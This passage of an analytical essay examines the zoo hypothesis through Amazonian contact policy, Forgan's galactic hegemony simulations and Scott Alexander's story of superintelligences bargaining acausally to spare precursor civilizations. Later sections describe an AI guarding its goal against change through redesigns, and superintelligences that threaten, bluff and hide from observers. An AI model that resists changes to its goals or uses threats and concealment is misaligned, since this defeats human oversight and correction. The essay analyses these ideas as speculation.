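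A figure in the same paper complicates the case for isolation. For 22 groups, population estimates from an average of 45 years before peaceful contact were 5.5 times as large as the populations at contact. Such old estimates are rough, but they suggest that isolated groups lost more people before peaceful contact than after it. Even when the government left these groups alone, other outsiders were attacking them, and diseases can travel through neighbouring peoples.

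### The dispute over controlled contact

Walker and Hill argued in *Protecting isolated tribes*, a June 2015 editorial in Science, that governments should replace "leave them alone" policies with controlled contact. As Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* summarises their reasoning, loggers, miners and smugglers will reach every group sooner or later, so governments should get there first, with doctors and interpreters who are ready to stay for at least a year. They consider it unethical to leave people to wait for an accidental contact.

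Walker, Kesler and Hill later found evidence that many isolated groups are already in trouble. For *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (2016), they used satellite images to measure the forest clearings of eight groups over 10 to 14 years. One group, of about 400 people, was growing. The other seven had fewer than 120 people each and showed no sizeable growth. The researchers recommend contact only if a population isn't growing and a well-organised contact is possible. Their method can mislead, because groups under pressure may give up gardening and live by hunting, which shrinks their clearings even if their numbers don't fall. It would also largely miss the Mashco Piro, the largest known uncontacted people at about 750, because they are nomads.

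In Survival International's *Open letter to U.S. anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert S. Walker*, ten Indigenous organisations called the proposal "both dangerous and illegal". One of them represents the Ache, the people who provided the best examples of safe contact. Time reported in 2016 that FUNAI had also rejected the proposal, in a letter signed by 18 experts.

The open letter accuses the two anthropologists of wanting forced contact, which isn't quite fair. The 2016 paper says that if people refuse peaceful contact, governments should strengthen the protection of their land instead. But someone would still have to approach them uninvited to find out whether they refuse.

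In *Isolated tribes*, a letter to Science, Feather (2015) makes the stronger objection that oil companies, loggers and governments want the land and would take over any programme of contact. Peru had already opened about a third of the Yora's reserve to gas extraction while officially leaving them alone. A government that breaks a rule as simple as leaving people alone probably can't be trusted to keep doctors in a remote village for years.

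Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Walker and Hill compare careful contact with isolation that loggers are already breaking, while their critics compare isolation that the state protects with the contacts governments have usually made. Each side's preferred policy looks better in its own comparison, and both comparisons may be right. Massaco is evidence for the critics' view, since FUNAI later reported that the population there was growing. Walker and Hill have the better argument where the state has lost control of the land but can provide lasting medical care, though states that have lost control of the land are often the least able to provide that care.

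### Consent when asking is contact

The critics also appeal to self-determination, arguing that isolated peoples have chosen to avoid outsiders and that nobody else has the right to overrule them. International law requires free, prior and informed consent before outsiders do anything on Indigenous land. Nobody can ask an uncontacted group for consent without contacting it, so campaigners conclude that outsiders must stay away.

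This shows that outsiders don't have consent to enter, but not that the people inside have agreed to go without medicine. Their traps and arrows clearly mean that they don't want intruders, but the intruders they know about may be gunmen, and shooting at gunmen isn't the same as refusing a measles vaccine. Hill and his colleagues report that people they interviewed after contact unanimously gave fear of killing and slavery as their main reason for having stayed isolated. Survival International quotes Wamaxuá Awá, whom outsiders first contacted in 2009, saying he would tell those still in the forest that "There's nothing in the outside for you". Neither side's testimony comes from a representative sample.

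Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* calls the idea that outsiders could explain the options first illusory, because people who have never seen a T-shirt can't be told in advance what joining a modern economy would mean. That seems right about full information, but people can have a real choice while knowing much less, as the base on the Envira River showed. For more than two decades, the Txapanawa came near the base and quietly took food from its garden, while the staff stayed put and didn't encourage contact. The group could watch these outsiders and decide whether to approach. Feather similarly proposes protecting the land and keeping medical teams ready in case people come out.

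Humanity has no such choice under the zoo hypothesis. Isolated peoples know that outsiders exist, but we don't know whether our keepers do, so our failure to call for help can't count as a refusal. Self-determination is perhaps the best argument for leaving isolated peoples alone, but it is an argument against keepers hiding from us. They would have to rely on the older arguments that news of their existence would harm us or end our independent development.

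### When a rule of non-interference lets people die

*Star Trek* imagines harder cases for this kind of rule than FUNAI has faced. According to Universe Today, the show's starship officers must obey the Prime Directive even if it means dying. In the episode "Pen Pals" (1989), earthquakes are about to destroy an inhabited planet. Captain Picard asks his officers whether they would also stop an epidemic or a war. He worries that each rescue would justify the next until the rescuers were controlling other people's history. Then he hears a child on the planet calling for help and decides that he can't ignore her.

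Brazil's policy suggests that one exception is less likely to lead to others than Picard fears. FUNAI has allowed contact to save a group's life since the late 1980s, and more than a hundred groups in Brazil remain uncontacted. Who applies the exception matters, which is why the 2020 ordinance alarmed people. But a rule with no exception can defeat its own purpose. In "Homeward" (1994), Picard is ready to let a whole people die as their planet loses its atmosphere because saving them would interfere with their development, even though their deaths would end that development.

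A defender of the strict rule might say that killing is worse than letting die. A contact team that brings measles has killed people, while a government that stays away has only failed to save them. This could justify staying away when about as many people would die with contact as without it. It is much less persuasive if many more would die without contact, and it gives no reason to refuse help that carries no risk.

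### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the measured harm of contact comes from disease. A machine from another star would be unlikely to carry measles, and a radio message can't. We can learn little from the evidence from Amazonia about how harmful contact would be if it brought neither disease nor the theft of land. People might still lose their confidence, their customs or their reasons for working things out themselves, but nobody has counted those losses as carefully as the deaths.

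Enforcement may also be harder in the Galaxy. Brazil has one government with legal authority over its part of the forest and still can't keep loggers out. The Galaxy may have no such government, and a single defector could end Earth's isolation.

The biggest difference is what the stronger party can do. FUNAI can't vaccinate people without approaching them, so it has to weigh the lives a doctor could save against the lives an infection could take. A superintelligence might be able to wipe out a virus without anyone noticing, and then it couldn't justify inaction by the danger of contact. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone, and as far as anyone can tell, humans eradicated it without help. If keepers were watching, either they were less capable than the hypothesis usually assumes, or they cared about something more than the people who died.

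## Could the first civilization impose the rule on all later ones?

A single early civilization might police the Galaxy better than Brazil polices its forests, because it could set the rules before any others appeared. This lasting power over later civilizations is called hegemony, and under it only the first civilization would have to choose restraint.

### The Codex Galactica

Newman and Sagan (1978) suggested in *Galactic Civilizations* that a civilization a million or a hundred million years ahead of ours might impose an "unbreakable Codex Galactica", a law against colonizing or contacting any planet that already has inhabitants. They credit the idea to a 1966 book by Sagan and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii, so it is older than Ball's zoo hypothesis.

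Newman and Sagan give the codex only a paragraph, and their main argument, that settlers spread slowly, makes it harder to believe. In their model, colonists from the nearest civilization would have reached Earth only if that civilization had lasted more than 30 million years, or 13 billion if its population never grew. Police who spread that slowly would be useless, but they wouldn't have to move the way settlers do. Newman and Sagan also expect that neighbours who picked up Earth's radar and television might head straight here.

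In 1987 Martyn Fogg proposed the interdict hypothesis. He modelled how the first civilizations might spread and meet, and suggested that they would leave some living worlds alone for the information those worlds could provide. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (Forgan 2016) summarises the interdict as an order forbidding anyone to contact us or reveal themselves, for our sake and for theirs. Someone has to enforce such an order.

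The rule would have to cover the whole Galaxy, because stars drift relative to one another. The Sun has gone around the Galaxy about 20 times since Earth formed, so a treaty among our present neighbours would have protected Earth only briefly. Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024) credits this point to Brin. It credits the usual answer to Bracewell, who suggested that a "pre-emptive civilization" might have set the rules for all later ones.

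The order would also have to be very old. Centauri Dreams suggests that a zoo might begin only when a species becomes able to detect its observers, so the keepers would not have to guard its planet for billions of years beforehand. A reader of the site replies that somebody would have settled Earth long before then. If the Galaxy has been full of capable travellers for most of Earth's history, the reader is right, and the codex must have protected a planet of microbes for roughly three billion years. Its definition of "already populated" would then have to include microbes.

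### How long would the first civilization be alone?

In 2011 Thomas Hair tried to estimate the first civilization's head start. He drew each civilization's arrival time, the date when it can first receive messages from other stars, at random from a bell curve. Most civilizations arrive close together near the middle of the curve, but the first is usually far out in the early tail, well before the second. In Hair's simulations it was alone for up to about 300 million years, long enough to cross the Galaxy 300 times at a tenth of the speed of light.

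The long wait depends on the shape of the curve, which nobody knows. *Monte Carlo estimation of the probability of causal contacts between communicating civilisations* (2020) discusses several alternatives, including one in which civilizations appear at random but at a steady average rate. If 10,000 civilizations appeared this way over 10 billion years, the average gap would be a million years, and the first gap would be no longer than the others. The first civilization might still be spreading when the second arose. With only 100 civilizations, the average gap would be 100 million years, so hegemony is easier in a galaxy with fewer civilizations.

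### Forgan's broken chain

The astrophysicist Duncan Forgan replied to Hair the same year in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*. He objected that a head start does little to help the first civilization impose a rule on the next one if the next one is too far away to hear about the rule.

Forgan scattered 100, 1,000 or 10,000 civilizations around a ring of stars 7 to 9 kiloparsecs from the Galaxy's centre, where conditions probably suit life. A kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years. He ran each version 10,000 times, and for each civilization and the next one to arrive he calculated

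H = c²Δt² − d²

where c is the speed of light, Δt is the gap between the two arrivals and d is the distance between them. If H is positive, a signal from the earlier civilization can reach the later one before the later one is able to listen, so the newcomer grows up with the older culture's rules. If H is negative, the newcomer has already formed its own customs when the first message arrives. Forgan calls an unbroken run of good links a "chain of culture".

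In Forgan's results, H swings between positive and negative, with an average close to zero. He also ran a sparse and a crowded version of a more detailed simulation of how stars, planets and life form. The chain broke at least once in all 30 sparse runs, and H was usually negative in the crowded version. He concluded that the Galaxy would contain several partial hegemonies and no total one.

### A problem with the units

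Light travels about 307 kiloparsecs in a million years. These results depend on that figure, and the preprint of the paper seems to get it wrong. Forgan reports that H is about 2,000 early in the sparse simulation, and takes this to mean that a civilization can broadcast for about 50 million years before the next one is able to listen. But the square root of 2,000 is about 45 kiloparsecs, which light crosses in about 150,000 years. It would take 50 million years only if light traveled at about one kiloparsec per million years, which is about 300 times slower than it does.

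The simple ring model looks wrong too. The ring is 18 kiloparsecs across, so H can't be lower than −324. For 10,000 civilizations with the spread of arrival times Forgan used, a typical gap in the middle of the curve is about 0.4 million years, which makes H more than 10,000. But Forgan describes positive and negative swings of about the same size.

A short calculation gives the number of broken links the ring model should have shown. Two random points on the ring are on average about 10 kiloparsecs apart, a distance light crosses in about 33,000 years. A link breaks if the next civilization arrives sooner than that. If arrival times follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance that two given civilizations arrive within a short time τ of each other is about τ/(σ√π). For τ = 33,000 years and σ = 1.5 billion years, as in Forgan's main runs, the chance is about one in 80,000. Multiplying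 it by the number of pairs gives the expected number of broken links.

| Civilizations | Pairs | Expected broken links | Share of links broken | Chance that none breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.06 | 0.06% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 6 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | about 50 million | 600 | 6% | practically zero |

The last row allows for a few close pairs that have a third civilization between them. Forgan also tried narrower spreads with 10,000 civilizations. The narrowest, 650 million years, would break about 1,300 links, or 13 per cent. With light moving 300 times too slowly, even 100 civilizations would have about 17 broken links out of 99, which is much closer to his description of a chain that breaks "quickly and easily".

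This calculation is a check on the preprint, not a published correction, and the journal version may have different figures. It also can't determine what happens in the detailed simulations, where the gaps and distances follow different patterns.

Forgan's conclusion holds in part, since with 1,000 civilizations or more, at least one link almost certainly breaks. A link breaks when two civilizations arise within a few tens of thousands of years of each other, too close together for the earlier one to shape the later. This does little harm if older civilizations are still around, because both newcomers could still have heard from all of them while developing. The first civilization's message would come too late only if another civilization arose almost immediately after it, which happens in about one run in 10,000 with Forgan's main settings.

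An enforcer that lasts for billions of years doesn't need an unbroken chain. Forgan accepts this exception, describing a civilization that survives long enough to "repair" the chain wherever it breaks, but he thinks it improbable because that civilization has to come early. But one civilization has to be first. It is doubtful whether that one would last and care what the others do.

### One club or many cliques

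Forgan's later study deals with lifetimes directly. It sorts civilizations by order of arrival and makes the first one the leader of a group. A later civilization joins if the leader's signal can reach it in time and both exist long enough to communicate. Any civilization left out starts or joins another group. A single group would be a Galactic Club, and several would be "Galactic Cliques", each with its own customs.

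The civilizations usually formed cliques. When they lasted 100,000 years and their arrivals were spread over 100 million years, almost every civilization was on its own until there were more than 300 of them. When they arrived within a million years, the number of groups fell to about three. Forgan considers such close timing unlikely, since something would have to synchronise evolution on planets thousands of light years apart. Gamma-ray bursts could reset life on many worlds at once, but each burst would sterilise only planets within a few kiloparsecs.

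It is less clear how long civilizations must last to form a single club, because Forgan gives a minimum of about 250,000 years in his results, much longer than a million in his conclusion, and several million in his abstract. The abstract's figure fits his method best. If 500 civilizations arrive with a spread of a million years, the first and last are typically about six million years apart, so a leader must last about that long to meet them all. With a spread of 100 million years, it would need to last about 600 million. By the same reasoning, leaders that last 100,000 years should leave dozens of groups, not three.

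Hair thought that a long gap after the first civilization helps it establish hegemony, while Forgan found that civilizations need to arrive close together. Both can be right, because they make different assumptions about how long civilizations survive. A long gap gives a first civilization more time to prepare if it lasts, but if it dies early, its successors have to appear soon enough to learn the rule from it.

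If the first civilization were immortal, the rules of Forgan's model would let it recruit every civilization that arrived more than about 65,000 years after it. With 500 civilizations and a spread of a million years in their arrival times, about nine runs in ten should then produce a single club, and nearly all should if the spread is 100 million years. Forgan says that even one ancient, long-lived civilization fails to unite the Galaxy, but he seems to base this on runs in which lifetimes vary widely. Any civilization could get the exceptionally long life in those runs, and the first rarely would.

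Forgan also allows that Earth may lie in a region held by a "conservative clique" that has banned contact. This is hard to reconcile with his own results, in which groups can stretch across the habitable part of the Galaxy and overlap, so a neighbour from another clique could ignore the ban. He suspects that if the whole Galaxy follows one rule, somebody probably imposed it by political or military means.

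### Policing a galaxy at the speed of light

H indicates only whether a signal can arrive in time. A civilization that hears the rule might ignore it, so an enforcer needs machines near enough to act.

Travel is much slower than signalling. Forgan notes that hegemony by physical presence would be essentially impossible at the speed of the fastest human spacecraft, which he puts at a hundred-thousandth of light speed. Crossing ten kiloparsecs at that speed would take more than three billion years. At a tenth of light speed, the same trip would take about 330,000 years, so a civilization with Hair's head start could put machines everywhere long before it had any rivals.

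It would then have to give those machines a great deal of independence. A report from one edge of the Galaxy takes up to 100,000 years to reach the other, and the reply takes as long again. Even a fairly close police post could be too far away. Suppose a young civilization launches a starship at a tenth of light speed, and the nearest post is D light years away. Light from the launch takes D years to reach the post, and an interceptor as fast as the starship takes another 10D years to cover the same distance, or 11D years in all. The starship would reach a star four light years away in 40 years, so the post would have to be within about 3.6 light years to catch it. No other star is that close to the Sun. The police would therefore need a post in practically every system they wanted to control.

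The fixed constitution that Good gave his galactic government would suit such posts, because they don't need to consult one another if they all apply it the same way. They also don't need to act at the same moment, which weakens another objection. Centauri Dreams' *Spatial-Temporal Variance Explanation for the Fermi Paradox* (2022) argues that empires hundreds or thousands of light years across are implausible, partly because fast travel puts clocks out of step. But at a tenth of light speed, a clock loses only about 5,000 years in a million, and the machine carrying it can calculate the correction, so the delay in getting news is a far bigger problem.

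### Could an AI keep the same goal for a billion years?

Forgan's lifetimes apply to civilizations, but a civilization could leave behind an AI that outlasts it. That AI could enforce the codex only if it kept enforcement as a goal.

Random damage is probably the easiest threat to deal with. If a copy of the AI's instructions has a one in a million chance of corruption each year, a single copy would be corrupted about a thousand times in a billion years. If the AI instead keeps three copies, compares them every year and repairs any copy that differs from the other two, the chance that two fail in the same year is about three in a trillion, or about 0.3 per cent over a billion years. With five copies, three would have to fail in the same year, and the risk over a billion years would be about one in a hundred million. These numbers assume that the copies fail independently, so a design flaw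 present in all of them could still make them fail together.

An AI that cares about the codex also has a reason to protect that goal, since a future version with another goal might stop enforcing it. Redesigning itself is therefore risky, because it has to be sure that each new version keeps the same goal, perhaps through thousands of redesigns. But if it never improves, a newcomer might overtake it. An early civilization might avoid this problem by reaching the limits of what physics allows before anyone else arrives, since it would then have nothing left to improve. Whether technology has such limits is unknown, but a head start of 300 million years would give it a good chance of reaching any that exist.

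Even if the wording of a rule is preserved, someone has to interpret it. The codex protects populated planets, and its enforcers would have to decide whether microbes count as a population and whether an AI built by the inhabitants belongs to the protected civilization or is a new power to be restrained. Enforcers at posts thousands of light years apart could reach different answers even with their instructions intact, and they might not learn that they disagreed until long after they had acted.

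A few rogue posts might not matter much. If there were 100 billion posts and one in a billion went rogue, each of the 100 rogues would be surrounded by loyal posts with equally good technology. They would be supervised much more closely than a new civilization whose nearest enforcer was across the Galaxy. The system would be at serious risk if many neighbouring posts changed their minds together, because each could then confirm the others' mistake.

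### Telling newcomers about the rule

According to Centauri Dreams, Cambias has a practical objection to policing a reserve. A civilization that wants to keep others out of part of the Galaxy has to tell them to stay out. Firing on their ships is a clumsy way to do that, and a civilization with many star systems might fire back. He also thinks zookeepers can't hide, because any civilization able to operate between the stars gives off heat, radio waves and laser light that the zoo's inhabitants would detect.

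The argument about heat and light works best against a large, busy civilization nearby. A small, dormant machine in an asteroid needs very little power, so it would give off little heat or light. The warning would be harder to hide, because a notice that every passing starship can read might also be readable from Earth.

An enforcer with a post in each system could tell newcomers the rule privately once they are able to break it, instead of posting public notices. The codex would then have its own release condition, because humans would learn about the keepers when they were ready to launch a starship, or build an AI that could launch one, whether or not they had become wiser. A less friendly enforcer might disable the ship without telling them anything.

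Even with a perfect system of posts inside the Milky Way, the enforcer would have to turn away civilizations from other galaxies. These would have developed entirely outside its influence, and some might be older than it is. Being first in one galaxy gives no head start over civilizations in the millions of other galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg found within range of ours. The enforcer would have the advantage of defending a galaxy it already occupied, but an attacker that had taken over several galaxies might have far more resources.

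## A bargain between AIs that have never met: sparing those who might build the next one

A civilization that polices everyone else has to arrive first, survive for billions of years and care what the others do. In another proposal, AIs restrain one another without any of them needing to arrive first or meet the others. The most explicit version is Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, which he wrote in about 2011 and reposted on his blog in 2017. Its characters argue in steps that a reader can check, using a branch of decision theory that researchers take seriously, though the story is not evidence that any AI would behave this way.

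### The argument in the story

About 2.3 billion years ago, the inhabitants of a dying planet switch on a superintelligence called 9-tsiak. Within milliseconds, it works out that an older superintelligence probably exists and will destroy it. 9-tsiak can't win a war, but it could build weapons terrible enough to bargain with. To find out what terms it could get, it simulates the opponent it fears most, the oldest superintelligence. The simulated Older Brother persuades 9-tsiak to accept a much broader agreement than it had in mind.

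Without the dialogue, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A new superintelligence is almost certainly not the oldest, because only one can be.
2. One that is older by even a few days would have an unbeatable lead and probably different goals, so a newcomer with no agreement should expect to die.
3. The oldest superintelligence was new once too. It didn't know that it was the oldest, and it had the same fear.
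4. All of them therefore gain from a mutual promise that the stronger will spare the weaker, either by merging their goals or by leaving the weaker one its own star system.
5. A superintelligence can't pursue its goals if somebody destroys its makers before they build it. Each one therefore also commits itself to destroying any other that would not have spared its makers.
6. To be safe, every superintelligence has to spare all precursor civilizations, along with any species that might become one.
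7. Contact could change the makers' values, and with them the goals of the AI they build. Sparing them therefore means sending no signals or probes and hiding all large engineering works nearby.

The restraint ends when the precursors' own superintelligence arrives. In the last scene, set in 2114, a man asks the AI that looks after Earth why no aliens ever came. It replies that it stopped them, although it is only sixty years old.

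The first premise is weaker than it looks. Two readers of the story point out that an AI that arises early in the universe's history has a fair chance of being older than anyone it will meet. In Hair's simulations, the first civilization was alone for up to 300 million years. But such an AI couldn't tell from looking at the sky whether it was the oldest, because under the seventh premise a galaxy full of obedient superintelligences looks just like an empty one. Alexander has the superintelligences hide to protect the makers' values, but hiding would also keep every newcomer unsure whether anyone is watching.

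A new superintelligence knows that nobody destroyed its makers before they built it. Any older superintelligence that could have reached them either spares civilizations that might build another or hadn't noticed this one. So the newcomer is probably alone or among AIs that follow a rule of sparing such civilizations, and it needs to know whether those AIs would also punish it for breaking that rule.

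The promise protects the future AI, and it protects the AI's makers only so that they can build it. If humans built a superintelligence that killed them all on its first day, nobody would have broken the bargain.

It is also unclear whether sparing a civilization includes rescuing it. If an asteroid threatens people who would otherwise build an AI, that AI has as much interest in someone deflecting the asteroid as in no one bombing the planet. But an AI that could exist only if someone brought life to a barren world has the same kind of interest, and such claims are endless. Alexander's AIs limit the bargain to civilizations that would arise if left alone. That limit seems sensible, but it doesn't follow from the premises.

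### Keeping a promise after it stops paying

9-tsiak spots the problem with the fifth premise. A superintelligence that already exists gains nothing by punishing someone who would have killed its makers, because their work is done. The Older Brother tells 9-tsiak to look up Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a numerical version of the puzzle. A traveller is dying in the desert, and for her dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once she is safely in the city, should she pay?

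Two well-known decision theories recommend that she not pay. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and, as Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains, nothing the traveller does in the city can put her back in the desert. Evidential decision theory recommends the act she would be most pleased to learn she had done, and once she is in the city, learning that she had paid would tell her only that she was $1,000 poorer. A traveller who follows either theory knows in advance that she won't pay, so she can't honestly promise to, and the driver will probably leave her behind. If the driver judges both kinds of traveller with 99 per cent accuracy, one who would pay loses $10,990 on average, compared with $990,000 for one who wouldn't.

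Precommitment, or binding oneself now to an action that may be against one's interests later, would save her. Yudkowsky and Soares think a rational agent shouldn't need to bind itself and should simply act as it would have wanted to commit itself to act. In their theory, functional decision theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure and imagines that output changing, along with everything that depends on it, including other people's predictions. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the universe that both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about a procedure giving a different output from the one it actually gives.

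The Older Brother applies the same reasoning to its own existence. If older AIs spared its makers because they expected it to be the kind of AI that punishes, then it will punish, even though its makers are no longer in danger. The comparison is loose, because the driver can study the traveller's face. An older AI may have spared the makers when their planet had only microbes, so it could only have guessed what sort of AI would come from there.

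Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*, posted on April Fools' Day 2018, uses a harder case called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks you for $5. On tails, it gives you $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying gets you nothing, but before the toss, a policy of paying is worth nearly $500,000 on average. Alexander connects this with the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of their society without knowing whether they will be rich or poor. An AI that chose its rules as if it didn't yet know whether it would come first or last would probably want the first to spare the last.

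### Making deals without meeting

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents that can't communicate, each acting on its model of how the other reasons. Most of the bargain in the story isn't strictly acausal, because the AIs expect to meet and are only settling terms early. The part about AIs that don't exist yet comes closer to being acausal.

*The Hour I First Believed* describes a bargain that involves no threats. One superintelligence wants to protect sentient beings, and another, in a different universe, wants to make paperclips. Each works out that the other probably exists. The second spares a small, undeveloped civilization in its own universe, and in return the first turns an uninhabited star in its universe into paperclips. The civilization doesn't need to offer anything itself, because the first superintelligence cares about it and provides the star in exchange for its survival.

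Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that computer programs can predict each other without getting stuck in an endless loop. His programs read each other's code and search for proofs up to a limited length. One kind, called FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots with high enough limits both find the proof and cooperate, even if they run in separate rooms and neither can affect the other's output. However, each has an exact copy of the other's code, which no AI would have for a stranger a thousand light years away, let alone for one that nobody has built.

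Evidential cooperation in large worlds doesn't require the agents to be copies of each other. It assumes that a big enough universe contains many agents who reason much as you do but want different things. Deciding to help them is then evidence that they are deciding to help you, because similar reasoning produced both decisions. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, models the value of this cooperation. In his model, an agent weights the help it would get from another kind of agent by the probability that any given stranger is of that kind. Doubts about whether the strangers reason similarly enough reduce the weight in the same way.

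His simplest cases have two kinds of agent with different goals, and each agent can spend its resources on either goal. The table shows how much better off an agent expects to be, under his formulas, if it cooperates than if it pursues only its own goal. In the middle column, the value of resources grows with their square root. In the last column, it grows with their logarithm, which flattens out much faster, and each agent has a billion units to spend.

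| Chance that a stranger has the other goal | Gain, square root | Gain, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.7% |

The square-root gains collapse because an agent that expects less help also gives less. So if an AI thinks that only one in a hundred agents that reason as it does cares about precursor civilizations, this kind of cooperation gives it almost no reason to spare them, unless its returns diminish very quickly or sparing them takes very few resources.

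### What the promise is worth

Alexander illustrates the promise of such a bargain with two civilizations a thousand light years apart, each about to build a superintelligence. The two AIs are equally likely to be the stronger one. The stronger takes everything unless they have an agreement, in which case they might share equally.

If all the resources at stake count as 1, an AI whose utility is the square root of its resources values a certain half at √0.5, or about 0.71, and an even chance of everything at 0.50, so it should take the deal. An AI with linear utility values the last star as much as the first, so both options are worth 0.50 to it, and a tiny disadvantage to either option decides its choice. A reader called aphyer notes that such an AI would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of everything to a certain half.

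The damage from war could reverse this preference. If fighting would destroy a tenth of the prize, the gamble is worth only 0.45 to the linear AI, so it would prefer a guaranteed half. This gives AIs with ordinary greed a reason to make peace with each other, but the reason doesn't extend to precursors, because they can't fight back.

A deal also doesn't require even odds. Another reader, Eponymous, argues that older AIs would demand a larger share. With square-root utility, an AI that has a 90 per cent chance of winning will accept any share above 81 per cent, and its rival will accept anything above 1 per cent. That leaves 18 per cent to bargain over. With linear utility, the minimum shares are 90 and 10 per cent, which leaves nothing. Diminishing returns therefore allow a deal even between unequal AIs, though the weaker one may get very little.

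An AI that is thinking of taking over an inhabited planet has a different calculation to make, because the planet's owners can't resist but an older enforcer might. Call the probability of such an enforcer *q*. Suppose that it destroys any AI that has harmed precursors and leaves an obedient one a share *s* of the galaxy. Suppose also that sparing precursors means giving up a fraction *f* of the galaxy. A linear AI should then obey if

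*qs* > (1 − *q*)*f*

The left side is what obedience saves if there is an enforcer, and the right side is what it wastes if there isn't. For square-root utility, *s* becomes √*s* and *f* becomes 1 − √(1 − *f*). In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, these are the lowest values of *q* at which obedience pays:

| Stars left alone | What an obedient AI keeps | Linear utility | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|
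| 10,000 | half the galaxy | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 14 million |
| 10,000 | one star | 99.99% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion | half the galaxy | 2% | 0.7% |
| 1 billion | one star | practically 100% | 99.94% |

The inputs are invented, but they show that the size of the reserve matters less than the enforcer's generosity. In the story, merging goals and keeping one's own star system are two ways of honouring the same promise. They differ greatly in value to a linear AI, because one star in 100 billion is worth almost nothing to it. It would obey for the sake of that star only if it were nearly certain of being punished otherwise.

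The smaller reserve covers only existing civilizations and assumes there are 10,000 of them, with one star each. Alexander's rule also covers species that might develop minds one day, which could mean reserving a billion stars or more. Hiding the engineering might mean giving up even more, since an AI couldn't wrap stars in solar collectors where a young civilization's astronomers would notice. If secrecy left an obedient AI with half the galaxy's value, the thresholds would rise to 50 per cent for linear utility and 29 per cent for square-root utility.

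### Can an AI that never existed punish anyone?

9-tsiak objects that beings who don't exist have no leverage. Armstrong (2017) makes the same point in *Acausal trade*, comparing a deal with agents who never exist to insurance sold too late. The hitchhiker benefits from being someone who pays, and she can become that person before the driver arrives. An AI can't do anything before it exists, and once it exists, it already has what the insurance would have covered. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* recommends making one blanket resolution, as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, but an agent has to exist to make even that resolution.

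The best reply is that the threat in the fifth premise comes from AIs that exist, so the unbuilt AI doesn't have to do the punishing. A superintelligence that destroys a planet of farmers prevents their descendants from ever building an AI that could punish it, but it may still have a lot to fear from an AI built 3,000 light years away, whose makers it would also have destroyed if it had reached them in time.

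Armstrong accepts this exception. An AI does gain by joining the deal if a large network of agents has committed itself to enforcing it. The argument therefore works for AIs that arrive later, but not for the network's founders. The first AI to adopt the rule had no enforcers to fear, and its makers were never in danger from anyone older. It would have had to adopt the rule because it mistakenly thought that someone older probably existed, or because it chose its policy as if it didn't know whether it was first. Armstrong thinks an AI would gain nothing by choosing its policy that way.

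### Why not bargain only with equals?

A reader called Loquat suggests that a sensible AI would make peace with every AI it met and ruthlessly conquer every civilization that hadn't built one, to keep new competitors from emerging. Loquat calls this the "market collusion" theory of AI.

An example in Treutlein's paper shows why this is a serious objection. Two players can do a lot for each other, and a third can do very little for either. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing the gains, gives the first two players 4.33 points each and the third 5.67. But the first two can get 5 each by dealing only with each other, so they have no reason to include the third, which is left with the 3 points it can produce for itself. A precursor civilization is in a similar position to the third player, but it isn't guaranteed even those 3 points, because the other two can take its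 planet.

One reply is that an AI's treatment of precursors is a sign of how it treats anyone weaker, so possible partners should be wary of an AI that destroys them. This might worry a partner that expects to become the weaker one, but not one that is confident of staying equally powerful.

A better reply comes from *The Hour I First Believed*, where Alexander suggests that some superintelligences will have altruistic values because their makers did. One such member might be enough to protect precursors throughout the club's territory, if it compensated the other members for leaving them alone. Giving up a single star would be trivial for an AI that owned millions. But the other members would also want compensation for the risk of a new rival, and that could be far more than a star. For less compensation, they might offer to spare the people but prevent them from ever building an AI. That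 would not protect the AI, which the promise in the fifth premise was supposed to do.

### Who pays for the punishment?

Punishing an AI that destroys less advanced civilizations means going to war with it, and it may have gained resources from the planets it conquered. Loquat points out that an AI committed to attacking the destroyer could lose everything, for the benefit of AIs that don't exist yet and will be its competitors if they ever do.

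The usual answer is that an AI rarely has to carry out a threat that everyone believes. If a war would use up a tenth of the punisher's resources, and one AI in a thousand defies the threat, the punisher can expect to lose 0.01 per cent of its resources for each AI it deals with. This works only if other AIs can tell a real commitment from a bluff, and an AI has good reason to bluff. Eponymous expects an arms race between lying and detecting lies, and the story assumes that the detectors win. Another reader, Naclador, doubts that they could, since people train neural networks instead of writing them line by line, which leaves no readable program to inspect. A superintelligence might redesign itself to be easier to read, but it would have to show that it hadn't hidden part of itself.

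A deeper difficulty is that an AI choosing policies in advance can also choose never to give in to threats, because giving in attracts more of them. Treutlein thinks it reasonable to assume that rational agents would refuse to give in to coercion. If they all refuse, nobody gains by threatening, and the fifth premise fails. 9-tsiak, however, opens the negotiation with threats of its own and then gives in to the Older Brother's threats almost at once.

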